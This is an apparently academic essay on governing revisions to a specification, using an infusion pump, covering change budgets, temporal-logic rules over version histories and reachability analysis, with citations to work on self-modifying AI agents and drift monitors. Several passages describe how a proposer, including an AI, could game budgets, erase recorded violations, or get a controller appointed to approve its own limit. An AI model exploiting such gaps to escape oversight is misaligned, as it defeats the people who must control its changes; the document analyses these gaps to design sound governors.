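Limiting the distance from a baseline requires a way to measure distance between whole specifications. *A Formal Specification of Dynamic Protocols for Open Agent Systems* (Artikis, 2010) provides one for rules that software agents can change while using them. In its example, a group of agents shares a processor under rules with several adjustable settings, such as whether access is first come, first served or random, and how many turns in a row an agent may have. Each combination of settings is a point in a space. The designer gives every setting a numerical value and chooses a metric, such as Euclidean distance, with extra weight on the settings that matter most.

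For the pump, a version could be the point (r, t), where r is the rate limit in ml/h and t is the stopping deadline in seconds. Suppose the designer counts each ml/h and each second as one unit:

d = |r − r′| + |t − t′|.

With a budget of 2 units measured from (10, 5), the committee may adopt (12, 5) or (11, 6), but not (12, 6). The version with a limit of 12 ml/h and a deadline of 3 seconds is 4 units away, which is too far, but if only loosening counts, it uses 2 units and passes. A distance budget can therefore allow some trades that a tighten-only rule would forbid.

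Artikis's own rule doesn't limit the total change from the first point. To favour gradual change, it permits a proposal if the new point is close enough to the current one. Designated agents may also raise the maximum distance while the system is running. To limit the total change, a designer would have to measure distance from the first point and keep the maximum distance constant.

The designer would also have to block changes that exceed the limit. In Artikis's framework, an agent that makes a forbidden proposal may face a penalty, but the proposal can still take effect. In one example, an agent proposes a change that the rules forbid because it would reduce the system's expected usefulness. The agent loses its right to vote, but the others adopt the change by three to two.

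Artikis warns that some thresholds may rule out every move from most points. For example, if the pump's hardware allowed only multiples of 2 ml/h, a 10% cap would rule out any increase.

### A budget for risk

Distance from the baseline is only a stand-in for harm, and in some fields people can estimate the risk itself. *An Approach for Using Probabilistic Risk Assessment in Risk-Informed Decisions* (2018), the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's Regulatory Guide 1.174, gives guidance on changes to a nuclear plant's licensing basis, the requirements on which its licence rests. A probabilistic risk assessment estimates the likelihood of accidents from the failure rates of a plant's parts and the ways failures can combine.

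A hospital could use the same kind of assessment to set a lifetime budget. If R(S) is the estimated risk under version S, the increases add up exactly:

R(Sn) − R(S0) = [R(S1) − R(S0)] + … + [R(Sn) − R(Sn−1)].

This works only if each assessment includes all the earlier changes. The amount of drug delivered after a pressure drop is a rough measure of risk, and S0 allows about 0.014 ml. Doubling either the rate limit or the stopping deadline alone would add another 0.014 ml. Two teams assessing these changes separately would therefore report increases totaling 0.028 ml, but the two changes together add 0.042 ml because the amount is the product of the rate and the time.

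A risk budget also handles trade-offs better than a distance budget. A limit of 12 ml/h with a deadline of 3 seconds lowers the measured risk, so it uses none of the budget. But the measure has to cover every important harm. The amount delivered after a pressure drop doesn't measure the effect of 12 ml/h on a patient whose pressure is normal.

Risk estimates change as knowledge improves. If a new study halves the estimated danger of high rates, the governor has to recalculate R(S0) and R(Sn) with the same model. Subtracting an old estimate for S0 from a new one for Sn would understate the accumulated increase.

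### A budget for statistical error

A governor that relies on tests may accept a bad revision by chance. Suppose each test has a 5% chance of accepting a revision that brings no improvement. After 50 independent tests of such revisions, the chance of at least one wrong acceptance is about 92%.

The remedy is to fix a lifetime allowance δ and divide it among the tests. The first test may have an error probability of at most δ/2, the second δ/4, the third δ/8 and so on. The probability that at least one of several events happens is never more than the sum of their probabilities, so

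P(any wrong acceptance) ≤ δ/2 + δ/4 + δ/8 + … = δ.

Lanotte's governor divides its error allowance among revisions in a similar way.

*Statistical Gödel Machines* (Wu, Yin and colleagues, 2025) applies the idea to AI systems that modify themselves. A Gödel machine is a theoretical program that rewrites itself only after proving that the change is useful. The paper replaces the proof with a statistical test of whether the modified system performs better than the current one. Its theorem holds for any allowances that add up to at most δ, even if the proposer chooses each candidate based on all earlier results. The errors in different tests don't have to be independent, but each test must be valid given everything that came before it. One way to ensure this is to freeze the candidate and then test it on fresh data.

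Halving the allowance with each test uses up the total, δ, quickly. Wu and colleagues suggest giving the k-th test δ/[k(k+1)], so the first three tests get δ/2, δ/6 and δ/12. Since 1/[k(k+1)] = 1/k − 1/(k+1), the first n allowances add up to δ[1 − 1/(n+1)], which is below δ. The tenth test still gets δ/110, compared with δ/1,024 under halving. For a given size of improvement, the amount of data a test needs grows roughly with the logarithm of 1 divided by its allowance. Each test under halving therefore needs a fixed amount more data than the one before, while under the slower schedule that increase keeps shrinking.

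Wu and colleagues simulated 2,000 histories in which a program repeatedly adjusted a numerical integration method. With only a quick screening test, 76.5% of the histories included at least one change that brought no improvement. With the error budget, none did, but the tests needed about nine times as much data. Testing every proposal at 5% also produced no errors, so the budget wasn't essential to this result.

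The budget made a difference in a second set of simulations, reducing the share of histories with a wrong acceptance from 3.35–3.95% to 0.15–0.20%, but it also lowered final performance. Nearly all the wrong acceptances it prevented were of changes with no effect, so the stricter tests mostly rejected harmless changes, along with some useful ones. One small improvement had a 28.7% chance of acceptance at an error allowance of 5%, but only a 4.6% chance at the allowance for the tenth test.

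Wu and colleagues also prove that such a system eventually stops changing if there is a fixed limit on how strong the evidence from any one test can be. The allowances shrink towards zero, and at some point no test can meet them. The system can keep changing under the lifetime guarantee only if the tests gather stronger evidence over time or share evidence in a way that keeps the tests valid. Starting again with a new δ would also let it continue, but without that guarantee.

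An error budget doesn't necessarily limit drift. It does in the Statistical Gödel Machine, because every accepted change must be an improvement by the same measure, but other procedures allow a small loss. Balachandran (2026), in *Pay Only for Disagreement*, presents a test that certifies an AI model update as safe if it increases the error rate by less than a tolerance ε. One error budget covers an unlimited series of updates and keeps the probability of any false verdict low. But if ε is 1 percentage point, twenty updates could add almost 20 points to the error rate even if every verdict is correct. The pump committee would also need a budget for distance or risk.

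### Replacing the baseline

S0 can't always remain the baseline. The hospital may buy pumps with a different mechanism, or clinicians may learn that the original limit was wrong. But replacing the baseline also renews the budget. If the committee uses its full 10% and then makes the current version the new baseline, the cap rises from 11 to 12.1 ml/h. After seven such resets the cap is about 21.4 ml/h, so the committee can again more than double the limit, which the rule was meant to prevent.

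*Evidence-Governed Adoption of Self-Generated Updates in Autonomous AI Agents* (Lonkar, 2026) proposes rules for an AI agent that modifies its own prompts, memory or tools. Each modification may reduce a protected capability by at most ε relative to the current reference version. A new reference version must pass a bridge test against the old one and may be worse by at most a tolerance ρ set in advance.

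After K replacements, the total loss relative to the first reference version is at most

ε + ρ0 + ρ1 + … + ρK−1.

The proof adds the differences along the chain of reference versions, and the intermediate terms cancel. For example, if ε is 2 points and each of three replacements may lower capability by 1 point, the agent can't fall more than 5 points below its original capability. The bridge tests share an error budget with all the other tests, so the bound holds with the probability that the budget guarantees.

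Bridge tests reveal drift but don't necessarily limit it. If each replacement may lose 1 point and there can be any number of replacements, the bound on the total loss grows without limit. A lifetime limit requires tolerances that add up to a finite total, such as 1 point, then 0.5, then 0.25, halving each time.

Lonkar's theorem also requires the same measure and the same distribution of test cases throughout. If the agent's users change, losses measured before and after the change can't simply be added together. The paper's only experiment uses synthetic data and tests the correction for biased evaluators, so there is no evidence yet on how bridge tests work in practice.

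### Change outside the declared scope

Some revisions are supposed to make a large difference in one area. *Where Did the Update Go?* (Usama and Qadir, 2026) therefore limits change only outside a scope that the developer declares before training an update, such as medical questions for a medical update to a language model. Leakage is the share of out-of-scope decisions that change. Testers can measure it without knowing the correct answers because it depends only on whether the old and new models agree.

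Suppose each update in a series changes decisions outside its own scope on at most a fraction ε of all inputs. After T updates, the fraction of inputs that lie outside every declared scope and get a decision different from the original model's is at most Tε. This again follows from the triangle inequality, with disagreement as the distance. The bound reaches 100% and becomes vacuous after about 1/ε updates, which is twenty updates at 5% each or fifty at 2%.

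Usama and Qadir tested a series of four updates on two language models. With ordinary training, the final models differed from the originals on 19.0% and 41.1% of inputs outside all the declared scopes. A training method that penalises departures from the old model's answers reduced these rates to 4.3% and 5.8%. For the models trained this way, adding up the four certified limits gave bounds of 12.0% and 17.6%, while comparing the final model directly with the original gave 5.2% and 6.8%. Keeping the original version available for comparison gives a much tighter bound.

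The declared scopes can also weaken the guarantee. The bound covers only inputs outside every declared scope, so if twenty updates each declare a different 5% of inputs, it covers none. The developer would need a separate limit on the total share of inputs declared.

### From models to specifications

These statistical results concern models and agents, whose behaviour testers can sample. To apply them to specifications, the governor needs a measure of the specification itself, such as the largest amount of drug it permits after a pressure drop. The governor can often calculate such a measure exactly, and then it needs no error budget. The measure, the meaning of its terms and the world model must also stay the same from S0 to Sn, or the differences between successive versions won't sum to the total change.

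A measure based on probability can miss a change in the specification if it is computed from the wrong runs. By analogy with Usama and Qadir's measure, the distance between two versions of the pump's specification could be the share of recorded runs that one allows and the other forbids. But a controller verified against S0 never exceeds 10 ml/h, so its records would give a distance of zero between S0 and a version allowing 20.8 ml/h. The hospital must therefore include runs that only the looser version would allow, and must fix the distribution of runs in advance.

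### When a small distance hides a large harm

A small change to a specification can do a lot of damage. If a drug becomes toxic at 10.8 ml/h, a 10% cap on total change lets the committee allow a toxic rate. Balachandran found a similar mismatch between the size of model updates and the harm they did. The study included two ways of making a model cheaper to run. Storing the weights with less precision had almost no effect on accuracy, but halving the rank of a weight matrix lowered accuracy by a median of 14 percentage points. Across the updates in the study, the share of changed predictions alone did not identify the most harmful ones.

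Sahoo, Chadha and colleagues (2026) developed *SAHOO*, a framework for monitoring AI systems as they repeatedly revise their own answers. It combines several signs of change into a drift index with a threshold of 0.44. On 63 tasks that test truthfulness, the mean index was 0.354, yet the researchers counted 170 violations of the system's constraints, mostly fabricated statements. Some of the paper's totals are inconsistent, so the exact count is uncertain, but a mean below the threshold clearly didn't ensure that the constraints held.

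A distance budget limits harm only if harm can't grow too quickly with distance. Suppose the designer can show that for some number L,

harm(S′) − harm(S) ≤ L × d(S, S′).

Then a budget of B limits the added harm to L × B. For a drug that suddenly becomes toxic at 10.8 ml/h, no useful L exists, and the hospital needs an invariant that keeps the limit below that rate. A risk budget is better where harm is easier to estimate than L.

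### When a proposer chooses how to spend the budget

A budget limits how much may change but leaves the proposer to choose what changes. If the cap is an average increase of 10% across all patients, a proposer could meet it by doubling the limit for one patient in ten, perhaps the children, and leaving everyone else's unchanged. Applying the cap to the largest increase for any patient would prevent this, as would separate budgets for children and adults. Separate budgets for the rate limit and the deadline would likewise stop a proposer from using the whole allowance on the more dangerous of the two. With separate budgets, however, the committee could no longer use spare allowance in one area to meet a need in another.

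The proposer can also use up the budget early, which matters when one budget covers several quantities. If the rate limit and the deadline share 2 units, raising the rate limit to 12 ml/h early leaves nothing for a longer deadline that patients may need later. The committee can recover the budget by lowering the rate limit again if the governor measures change from S0, but not if it keeps a running total. The hospital could release the budget gradually, for example half a unit a year, instead of all at once.

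Error budgets are open to a similar attack, because Wu and colleagues' schedule counts failed tests as well as successful ones. If nine hopeless proposals were tested first, the next proposal would have an allowance of δ/110. Their procedure permits screening on separate data before a formal test. Screening uses none of the allowance, so the governor can use it to discard many weak proposals. The governor could also limit how many formal tests each proposer may request.

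## Temporal logic over the history of versions

A hospital may want to combine a protected core with a cap on change, and add rules about order and timing, such as requiring a temporary exemption to end soon after it begins. Linear temporal logic (LTL) can express all of these rules in one language. Engineers normally use LTL to describe runs of a system, but it can also describe version histories if each state in the sequence is a version of the specification.

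### A trace whose states are versions

An LTL formula is true or false of a trace, which is a sequence of states. In the usual application, the trace is one run of the pump, and each state records the flow rate, the pressure and so on at one moment. Here the trace is the version history S0, S1, S2, …, and each step is one revision. Formulas combine statements about single versions, known as atoms, using "and", "or", "not" and temporal operators:

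| Operator | Meaning |
|---|---|
| X φ | φ holds in the next version. |
| F φ | φ holds in this version or a later one. |
| G φ | φ holds in this version and every later one. |
| φ U ψ | ψ holds in this version or a later one, and φ holds in every version before that. |
| Y φ | There is a previous version, and φ holds in it. |
| O φ | φ holds in this version or an earlier one. |

Y and O are past operators. The pump's rules need five atoms:

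- *core*: the version satisfies the protected core.
- *tighter*: the version is at least as tight as its predecessor. (S0 has no predecessor, so the atom is true there by convention.)
- *approved*: the hospital's safety committee has approved this version.
- *banned*: the version forbids the pump to run while its line is blocked.
- *exempt*: the version contains a temporary exemption that lets intensive care run pumps at up to 14 ml/h during a drug shortage.

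Below, *loosened* means "not *tighter*", so a version that is incomparable with its predecessor also counts as loosened. Although *tighter* relates two versions, the governor can compare them once, when it admits the new version, and store the result with that version.

Dell'Anna, Dastani and Dalpiaz (2018), in *Reasoning about Norms Revision*, classify changes to the rules of a multi-agent system in a similar way. They compare the paths through a model of the system that violate the old rules with those that violate the new ones, and call each revision a relaxation, a strengthening or an alteration. Because the comparison covers only paths in the model, it can miss a loosening. If the modelled pump can't exceed 18 ml/h, raising its limit from 20 to 25 ml/h doesn't change which paths are violations, but it would matter once somebody fitted a stronger motor. The comparison also leaves out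 penalties. In one of their examples, cutting a speeding fine from €10,000 to €5 leaves the set of violating paths unchanged, although more drivers would presumably speed.

### Five rules for the pump

| Formula | Read aloud | What it needs |
|---|---|---|
| G *core* | Every version satisfies the core. | Only the version itself |
| G (*loosened* → *approved*) | The committee has approved every version that loosens its predecessor. | A comparison with the predecessor and a record of approvals |
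| G (O *banned* → *banned*) | If any version so far has contained the ban, this one does too. | A past operator |
| G (*exempt* → F≤3 ¬*exempt*) | If a version contains the exemption, one of the next three doesn't. | A bound |
| G (#10 *loosened* ≤ 2) | At most two of the latest ten versions are loosenings. | Counting |

The approval rule works only if its atom, *approved*, refers to this particular version. If *approved* meant only that the committee had approved something recently, a proposer could use the approval of a harmless change to pass a different one.

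The rule about the ban protects a single prohibition. If the hospital applied it to every behaviour the pump could show, the result would be the monotonicity requirement again, G *tighter* in this notation. Applying the rule to a short list of prohibitions protects those and leaves the committee free to loosen the rest of the specification.

Plain LTL has no counting operator, but a formula can list the cases. If a third loosening occurs within ten versions, the current version is a loosening and so are two of the previous nine. There are 36 ways to choose those two, so the formula needs 36 alternatives. A limit of ten loosenings in any 100 versions, written out the same way, would need about 16 trillion. A program can enforce that limit by storing whether each of the last 99 versions was a loosening, then counting the loosenings among those and the new version.

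### Which rules a governor can enforce

When someone proposes a version, the governor knows only the history so far. By refusing proposals, it can enforce a rule only if every violation becomes certain at some particular version. All five rules have this property. The exemption rule looks forward, but it has an equivalent that looks only back:

G ¬(*exempt* ∧ Y *exempt* ∧ YY *exempt* ∧ YYY *exempt*).

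This formula means that no four versions in a row contain the exemption, so the governor refuses the fourth.

Without the bound, the rule would be G (*exempt* → F ¬*exempt*), meaning that every exemption eventually ends. No finite history can violate this rule, so the governor could never refuse a proposal for breaking it. Even if the last hundred versions all contained the exemption, the next one could remove it. Adding a deadline makes the rule enforceable, but the hospital has to choose how many versions to allow, and three may be too few for a long shortage.

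A rule that uses "until" can have the same problem. Suppose the hospital wants no loosening until an outside expert has reviewed S0. The formula ¬*loosened* U *reviewed* also requires the review to take place at some point, which the governor can't ensure by refusing versions. A variant called "weak until" drops that requirement, so the governor can enforce the rule by refusing every loosening that arrives before the review.

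A governor that refused every proposal would never break a rule that S0 satisfied, but it would be useless. *On Runtime Enforcement via Suppressions* (2018) therefore requires an enforcer to be transparent as well as sound, which limits how far it may interfere. In *Towards an Enforceable GDPR Specification* (2024), a transparent enforcer intervenes only when the system would otherwise violate the policy. Under that definition, the pump's governor must admit any proposal that keeps the history within the rules.

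The GDPR paper also distinguishes events that an enforcer can suppress from events it can cause. The governor described so far can only suppress. Suppose S4, S5 and S6 contain the exemption. The governor rejects any S7 that keeps it, but S6 then stays in force with the exemption. If nobody proposes a version without it, intensive care can use the higher limit for years without breaking the rule.

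To end the exemption after 30 days, the governor must be able to cause a revision that removes it. That revision would tighten the specification, so the current controller might no longer pass verification. The hospital would need a second controller, already verified against the stricter version, before it granted the exemption.

### Version time and system time

Temporal rules over versions use a clock that advances by one with each revision, no matter how much time passes between revisions. The pump runs in system time, measured in seconds. The same rule can mean different things depending on which clock it uses.

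Proposers have some control over how quickly versions accumulate. Under the counting rule, a committee that has just made two increases must adopt eight versions without a loosening before the next increase. It could do so in an afternoon by approving eight rewordings that leave the meaning unchanged. Even without such filler, two 5% increases in every ten versions would bring the rate limit to 20.8 ml/h by S71. A limit of two loosenings in any twelve months would make the committee wait, but it wouldn't cap the total increase either.

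The two clocks also conflict when a revision takes effect while the pump is still responding to an event. Suppose an alarm sounds under a version that requires the pump to stop within 5 seconds, and 3 seconds later a new version extends the deadline to 8 seconds. If the pump stops 7 seconds after the alarm, it is 2 seconds late under the old version but on time under the new one.

Lanotte judges each response by the version in force when the obligation arose, a convention known as origin-version semantics. The pump was therefore late. Lanotte proves that, under this convention, later revisions can't change an obligation's outcome or when that outcome is settled. This follows because exactly one version is in force at the moment of the alarm, and the outcome depends only on that version, the alarm and the recorded events.

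The alternative is to judge the response by whichever version is in force when the monitor evaluates it. Lanotte gives a counterexample to this active-version reading. After an event at time 0, the old version requires response v exactly one time unit later, and the new version requires response w instead. At time 1, v occurs and w doesn't. The response succeeds if the old version is still in force and fails if the new one takes over at time 1, so two histories with identical observed events can lead to opposite verdicts.

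This matters for the statistical tests in Lanotte's framework, which estimate how often a system meets a given version. Under the active-version reading, the success rate would also depend on when people revised the specification, so the tests would need a model of the revision process. This reading would also let proposers extend a deadline that was already running. Few people could push through a revision in the 5 seconds after an alarm, but if staff had 30 days to report an incident, someone could extend the deadline on day 29 so that a late report would count as on time.

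Origin-version semantics requires the monitor to keep each old version until every obligation under it has ended. For the pump's stopping rule, this takes a few seconds. The semantics is harder to justify for long obligations. Suppose the hospital requires staff to replace a patient's line within 30 days and then, after several infections, shortens the period to 7 days. A patient whose treatment began the day before the change would remain under the 30-day rule. The hospital could issue a separate instruction for such patients, which would create new obligations without changing the old ones.

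Carwehl, Vogel and colleagues (2023), in *Runtime Verification of Self-Adaptive Systems with Changing Requirements*, make the opposite choice. They translate each requirement into an observer, a small state machine that follows events and enters an error state if the system violates the requirement. When somebody changes a deadline, their method updates the observer's time limits and running timers but keeps its current state. If the pump's deadline fell from 8 seconds to 5 when an alarm was already 6 seconds old, the observer would immediately report a violation, even though the pump had broken no rule before the change.

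Carwehl and colleagues' main example, a network of sensors worn by a patient, shows why keeping the state helps. A central unit requests data, and each sensor must reply in turn within 2 seconds. If doctors add a glucose sensor while the unit is waiting, a restarted monitor would lose the record of which sensors had already replied. The updated observer keeps that record and waits for one more reply. In tests on a small microcontroller, updating an observer was more than five times as fast as replacing it, and the observers classified all 180 test traces correctly. Carwehl and colleagues want the monitor to reflect what the patient needs now, whereas Lanotte needs a record that nobody can alter afterwards. A hospital could run both kinds of monitor, using the updated one to control the pump and the origin-version one to check whether the pump complied.

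The hospital could also delay the change until no alarm is pending. *Using temporal logic to specify adaptive program semantics* (Zhang and Cheng, 2006) develops a logic for such switches, A-LTL, which adds to LTL an operator meaning "φ adapts to ψ under constraint Ω". The system first satisfies φ, then at some point stops being bound by it and satisfies ψ from the next state on. The pair of states on either side of the switch must satisfy Ω. For the pump, φ could be the 5-second rule, ψ the 8-second rule, and Ω the condition that no alarm is pending.

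Zhang and Cheng describe three ways to make a switch. In one-point adaptation, the system waits until it has met all its old obligations. This may never happen if new alarms keep arriving, so guided adaptation restricts what the system may do in the meantime to ensure that it meets them. In overlap adaptation, the new behaviour starts before the old obligations have ended. Lanotte's framework is similar in that new alarms come under the new version while old ones remain under the old version.

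### What the existing logics treat as a state

A-LTL can express exactly the same properties as LTL but makes switches easier to write. Its states are states of the running program, not versions of the specification. According to *Towards Runtime Adaptation of Actor Systems* (2017), the tool AMOeba-RT monitors programs against A-LTL formulas but can't carry out the adaptations itself. The observers of Carwehl and colleagues also follow the running system. A person decides how to change a requirement, and no formula restricts the series of changes.

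*Towards verifying global properties of adaptive software based on linear temporal logic* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2011) comes closer. It presents a versioned LTL that can state properties of different versions, and translates the formulas into ordinary LTL for checking. But the versions are programs for different modes of operation, such as a normal mode and an energy-saving mode. The logic describes how software behaves as it moves between these modes, not how a specification changes.

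Metric first-order temporal logic (MFOTL) isn't designed for versions either, but a governor can use it for them directly. It adds two things to LTL: time intervals, such as "within the last 30 days", and quantifiers, such as "for every version" and "some committee member". With these, the approval rule can require that somebody other than the proposer approved this very version in the past 30 days:

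G ∀v, p. *loosened*(v) ∧ *proposed*(p, v) → ∃a. a ≠ p ∧ O≤30 days *approved*(a, v).

A hospital could check this formula against a log in which each entry records a proposal, an approval or a new version. *Runtime Monitoring of Metric First-order Temporal Properties* (Basin, Klaedtke and colleagues, 2008) gives an algorithm for monitoring such formulas as the log grows. The algorithm allows past operators without restriction but requires a bound on future operators, so "eventually" needs a deadline here too. According to a longer version of the paper, the monitor discards any information it won't need for later checks. A governor would therefore not have to reread the whole history for each proposal.

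*The MonPoly Monitoring Tool* (Basin, Klaedtke and Zălinescu, 2017) describes a program based on this algorithm. An extension of its language adds aggregation operators, which can express the counting rule without a long list of cases. *Maris* (2025) already uses MonPoly to check what teams of AI agents do. MonPoly examines the log of events, and any output indicates a violation and triggers a response, such as blocking the action. A governor could work the same way by adding each proposed version to a copy of the log and admitting the version only if MonPoly outputs nothing. The GDPR paper describes another tool, WhyEnf, that recognises certain classes of enforceable MFOTL formulas, so the hospital could also check whether some of its rules are enforceable before relying on them.

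### Rules that change the past

Legislatures sometimes change the law retroactively. *When Do Rule Changes Count-as Legal Rule Changes?* (King, Dignum and Jonker, 2016) develops a logic for such changes. Each state has two indexes, one for the version of the rules and one for the time. The same Monday can therefore appear twice, once under the rules in force that day and once under a version that legislators adopted on Wednesday and backdated. Operators let a rule refer to the previous moment, all past moments, the same moment in the previous version, and the same moment in all past versions.

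Of the work described here, this comes closest to treating versions of the rules themselves as states. But it is not a full language for meta-specifications, because it has no operators for counting or deadlines and no relation for expressing that one version is tighter than another.

With these operators, King and colleagues can require that a change not make anyone a criminal retroactively. For every past moment that the new version covers, anyone innocent under the previous version must also be innocent under the new one. For the pump, it is probably more useful to require the reverse, that no revision may turn a recorded violation into compliance, because an AI proposer trying to improve its record would have more reason to erase old violations than to create them.

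One of King and colleagues' cases is based on British tax law. The original rule taxed residents who belonged to business partnerships at home or in Jersey. After a court challenge, the government retroactively exempted members of Jersey partnerships, then partly reversed this, and finally voted to restore the original rule with effect from the beginning. When King and colleagues added the human-rights condition, the last vote could repeal the current rule but couldn't restore the original, because that would have made people retroactively guilty. This left no tax rule at all.

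A governor could make the same mistake if it checked each edit in a revision separately. Suppose a revision deletes the limit of 10 ml/h and adds one of 16 ml/h, and the core requires any limit in the specification to be at most 15 ml/h. If the governor admitted the deletion and refused the addition, the pump would have no limit. The governor should admit or refuse the revision as a whole, and the core should require that a limit exists.

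Retroactive changes can also undo other changes. In another example, parliament passes a law that anyone who builds a fence must paint it white. The monarch later repeals the law retroactively, and parliament then retroactively removes the monarch's power to repeal laws. The repeal loses its effect, and the duty to paint the fence returns. The hospital can avoid such chains by keeping a history that the governor can only add to. If the hospital finds that S3 was a mistake, it adopts a new version that corrects the mistake instead of declaring that S3 was never in force.

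*Governing Governance* (King, 2016) adds a formal way to check concrete rules against more abstract ones above them, such as national regulations against a human-rights charter. Applied to a version history, this check would be a condition on each version, like the protected core. Earlier work by Governatori and Rotolo, which King and colleagues discuss, has separate operations for ending a rule and for removing it entirely. But the conditions for a change in that work refer to a single state, so a change can't depend on earlier versions or on its own hypothetical effects.

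### Permissions and violations

Rules about who may change a specification involve obligation and permission, and some researchers doubt that LTL can represent these properly. Governatori (2014), in *Thou Shalt is not You Will*, presents a fictional privacy act as evidence. It has three provisions:

- Nobody may collect personal information without a court order.
- Destroying illegally collected personal information before accessing it excuses the collection.
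- Nobody may collect medical information unless they have permission to collect personal information.

Suppose a company without a court order collects both personal and medical information, then destroys the personal information unread. Destroying it makes up for the illegal collection of personal information, but the company never had permission to collect that information, so collecting the medical information was illegal. Governatori consulted about a dozen legal professionals, and they all agreed.

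Governatori translates "forbidden" as "never happens" and "permitted" as "eventually happens". The third provision then includes the formula G ¬A → G ¬D, where A is the collection of personal information and D the collection of medical information. This means that if nobody ever collects personal information, nobody ever collects medical information. Because the company did collect personal information, the "if" part is false and the formula places no limit on D. All the formulas hold, so the company counts as compliant under this translation.

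Alechina, Dastani and Logan (2016), in *Expressibility of Norms in Temporal Logic*, reply that the translation is at fault. Permission to do something doesn't mean that it will happen. They describe the compliant and violating runs directly, with C for the court order and B for the destruction of the data:

- Fully compliant: G (C ∨ (¬A ∧ ¬D)).
- Compliant after making amends: F (¬C ∧ A) ∧ G (¬C ∧ A → F B) ∧ G (¬C → ¬D).
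- Violating: F (¬C ∧ (D ∨ (A ∧ ¬F B))).

Every run falls into exactly one of these classes. The company's run is a violation because the company collected medical information without a court order.

The reply settles whether LTL can express the act. Governatori had conceded that the example defeats only one translation, but he considered it useless to write formulas from a list of legal and illegal runs, because people would first have to do all the legal reasoning themselves. This objection is still fair for statutes with hundreds of interacting exceptions. It is less serious for a meta-specification, because the people writing it can choose a few rules and decide in advance what each one means.

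People who write these rules in temporal logic can still make Governatori's mistake. Suppose the hospital lets the committee extend the stopping deadline only if it has permission to raise the rate limit, and that permission requires the consent of an outside board. Someone might write G ¬*raised* → G ¬*extended*, which confuses raising the limit with having permission to raise it. An unauthorised increase in the rate limit would then allow the committee to extend the deadline. The correct formula refers to the consent itself: G (¬*consent* → ¬*raised* ∧ ¬*extended*).

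The formula for making amends is useful where a hospital permits emergency changes. A doctor might need to loosen the specification at night, before the committee can meet. The hospital could excuse this if the committee later ratifies or reverses the change, but the committee again needs a deadline. Alechina and colleagues note that a real privacy act would set a time limit for destroying the data. With a 48-hour limit, the governor could admit the emergency version at once and automatically restore the previous one if the committee had not acted by then.

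## Whether permitted revisions can lead to an unsafe specification

A governor checks revisions one at a time, as people propose them. The hospital may want to know in advance whether a sequence of permitted revisions can end in a version that allows harm. This is a reachability problem. Each possible version is a state, each permitted revision is a transition from one state to another, and the problem is to determine whether any unsafe state can be reached from S0. Researchers in access control have studied this problem for fifty years, because permissions to use files and programs change in much the same way.

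### Two reasonable rules that combine badly

Suppose the pump's specification also lists who may approve changes to the rate limit and records who approved the current one. In S0, the limit is 10 ml/h and the safety committee is the only approver. The hospital has two revision rules:

- **Raise:** any approver may raise the limit from 10 to 12 ml/h.
- **Delegate:** any approver may add a program to the list of approvers.

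The committee wants the Delegate rule so that it can leave routine approvals to the pharmacy's dose checker, a program that compares proposed limits with published ranges. Each rule is harmless alone, because only the committee could change the limit under Raise, and the limit would stay at 10 under Delegate even if the list of approvers grew.

Call a version unsafe if the pump's own controller approved its limit. The committee would never appoint the controller, so assume that it doesn't. If the dose checker and the controller are the only programs on the network, there are nine reachable versions:

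| Fewest revisions from S0 | Approvers | Limit |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Committee | 10 |
| 1 | Committee | 12, approved by the committee |
| 1 | Committee, checker | 10 |
| 2 | Committee, checker | 12, approved by the committee |
| 2 | Committee, checker | 12, approved by the checker |
| 2 | Committee, checker, controller | 10 |
| 3 | Committee, checker, controller | 12, approved by the committee |
| 3 | Committee, checker, controller | 12, approved by the checker |
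| 3 | Committee, checker, controller | 12, approved by the controller (unsafe) |

A program can build this table by breadth-first search. It starts at S0, collects every version one revision away, then every new version one revision further, and stops when it finds an unsafe version or nothing new. Here it finds the shortest bad sequence after three revisions:

1. The committee adds the dose checker to the approvers.
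2. The dose checker adds the controller.
3. The controller raises its own limit to 12 ml/h.

Every step follows a rule. The search checks only whether the rules permit the checker to add the controller, not whether the checker ever would. A bug or a convincing request from the controller could be enough to make the checker add it.

The governor could refuse any version whose limit the controller approved, and this hospital should add that rule. But someone has to think of the rule first, and the search can reveal the problem before it occurs in practice. A refusal at step 3 would also leave the controller on the list of approvers.

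Exhaustive search works for much larger examples. Twenty programs and 100 possible limits give about 105 million combinations of list and limit, which a computer can still check. But the search may never finish if revisions can keep adding new programs, pumps or clauses.

### Why no general test exists

In *Protection in Operating Systems* (1976), Harrison, Ruzzo and Ullman asked the same question about permissions on a shared computer. Their model is a table with a row for each subject (such as a running program) and a column for each object (such as a file or another subject). Each cell lists the subject's rights over the object. A command checks whether certain cells contain certain rights and, if they do, carries out a fixed series of operations. Each operation adds or deletes a right, or creates or destroys a subject or object.

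A right leaks if some sequence of commands adds it to a cell that didn't contain it before. Checking whether a right can leak is of little use unless the analysis leaves out trusted people who could pass the right on but won't, which is why we assumed in the pump example that the committee would never appoint the controller.

Harrison and colleagues proved that no algorithm can decide, for every set of commands and every starting table, whether a given right can leak. They did this by turning any Turing machine into a set of commands that imitates it. A Turing machine is a simple model of a computer, in which a head moves along a tape and rewrites one symbol at a time, depending on the symbol it reads and the machine's internal state. The construction works as follows:

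1. Each tape cell the head has visited becomes a subject. Each subject owns the next one, which keeps the cells in order.
2. If a cell contains the symbol X, its subject has a right called X over itself.
3. If the head is at that cell and the machine is in state q, the subject also has a right called q over itself.
4. Each instruction becomes a command. Take the instruction "in state q, reading X, write Y, move left and go to state p". Its command looks for a subject that has q and X and a neighbour on its left. It deletes q and X, gives the subject Y, and gives the neighbour p.
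5. When the head moves past the last cell, a command creates a new subject.

At most one command applies at any moment, so the table's changes must match the machine's steps. The right that represents the final state leaks exactly when the machine reaches that state, and no algorithm can decide this for every machine. Harrison and colleagues also constructed one fixed set of commands that simulates a universal Turing machine, which can run any other Turing machine. For that set, no algorithm can decide from every starting table whether the right will leak.

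Rules for revising a specification can have the same power. Clauses can serve as subjects if a revision can add clauses, test how they refer to each other and change several at once. Unbounded numbers can also make a question undecidable. *Reachability Analysis for Attributes in ABAC with Group Hierarchy* (2021) cites earlier work in which this happened to the question of who can acquire a role, once role parameters could take infinitely many values. The hospital can avoid this problem for the rate limit by allowing only multiples of 0.1 ml/h up to the pump's physical maximum.

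If a sequence of permitted revisions leads to an unsafe specification, trying longer and longer sequences will eventually find it. *Towards a Uniform Framework for Dynamic Analysis of Access Control Models* (2017) describes heuristics for trying promising sequences first. But a search that has found nothing so far doesn't prove that no such sequence exists, because the shortest one may be longer than any tried.

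The theorem doesn't rule out proofs about particular systems. Harrison and colleagues compare it to the result that no algorithm can decide whether an arbitrary grammar is ambiguous, even though people can write a grammar for a programming language and prove that it is unambiguous.

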